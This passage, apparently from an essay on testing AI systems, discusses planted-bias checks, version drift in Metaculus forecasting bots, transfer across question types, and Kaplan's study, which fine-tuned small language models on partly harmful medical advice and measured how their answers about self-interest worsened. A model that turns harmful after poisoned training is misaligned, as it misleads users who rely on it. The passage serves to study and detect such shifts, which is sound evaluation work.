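The altered estimates must never reach anyone who might act on them. The testers should tell the experts in advance that some estimates are altered, without saying which, and exclude those cases when measuring the real system's errors. They also need to alter any accompanying explanation to match, because experts who see "expected level 240 cm" beside an altered forecast of 245 cm can spot the change without knowing anything about rivers.

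Kaplan's study did something close to this, with a measuring procedure in place of the experts. Kaplan tested whether sets of questions could detect unwanted changes in two small language models. As a control, each version was tested twice and the two sets of answers were compared, which should differ only by chance. On one set of questions, 2 of the 40 differences were significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance. Kaplan then created changes of known strength by training the models on medical advice, a chosen share of which was subtly harmful. When all the advice was harmful, the main model's share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest fell by 12 percentage points. Another set had only 35 questions and could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points, so finding no change there would have been weak evidence that the model had not changed.

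The experiments with biased medical advice and with a scripted AI also showed people deliberately wrong output, but they studied how people respond to it. A planted-bias test would use how often experts catch the planted biases to interpret a null result about the real system. Airports have long used a similar check, with software that adds fake weapons to luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them.

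### How long a result lasts

A test result applies to one version of a system, and developers can change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In Metaculus's contests, bot makers may update their bots during the season, so each score is an average over a changing group of systems.

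General verdicts can also become outdated. In August 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and a year later that this had probably been true at the time but AI forecasters were now close.

AI systems change often, which makes these sample sizes harder to reach. Five years of Metaculus questions might be enough to confirm a gap of 1.25 points, but the bots would change many times in that period. Testers can ask more questions at once, or keep an old version running until the test is over. They can also make the claim about a developer's latest system, whichever version that is when each question is asked. The result then describes that developer's record and may not hold for the next version.

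Developers can also train away an error once testers publish it, which is good for users but makes the old test cases much less useful. For example, a retest of the defended KataGo with only the original ring attack would have suggested that the problem was solved. Testers should tell the developer about the pattern but keep some examples private, and look for new variations in each retest.

A finding of efficiency can stop being true even if the system stays the same, because people keep learning, as Go players did from the ring attack. Users should keep checking a system after it passes, though a small routine check will catch only large problems. A monthly check of 50 independent cases has an 80% chance of detecting a correction that removes 16% of the squared error. Combining a year of cases gives the same chance of detecting a correction that removes about 1.3%, provided the system hasn't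 changed during the year.

### How far a result carries to other domains

Results on one kind of question are weak evidence about performance on another. Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that doing well on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general. Benchmark questions tend to cover whatever interests a platform's users, and many of the automatically generated ones follow a few templates.

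Performance may differ by question type even within one contest. In spring 2026, Metaculus's bots trailed the professionals by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numerical ones. There were only 9 multiple-choice and 27 numerical questions, so these differences could be due to luck. If they are real, a contest with more numerical questions would have had a different winner.

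Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions. One conditional question is how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions are also harder to test. In this example, if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won.

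Changing the system's settings can affect the result as much as changing the subject. In Kaplan's study, one model showed no detectable change after training on advice that was 75% harmful, though the test could reliably detect a shift of about 3 percentage points. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, it gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than a model trained only on correct advice. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a hospital that tests a system with full reasoning should test it again if it switches to a cheaper setting.
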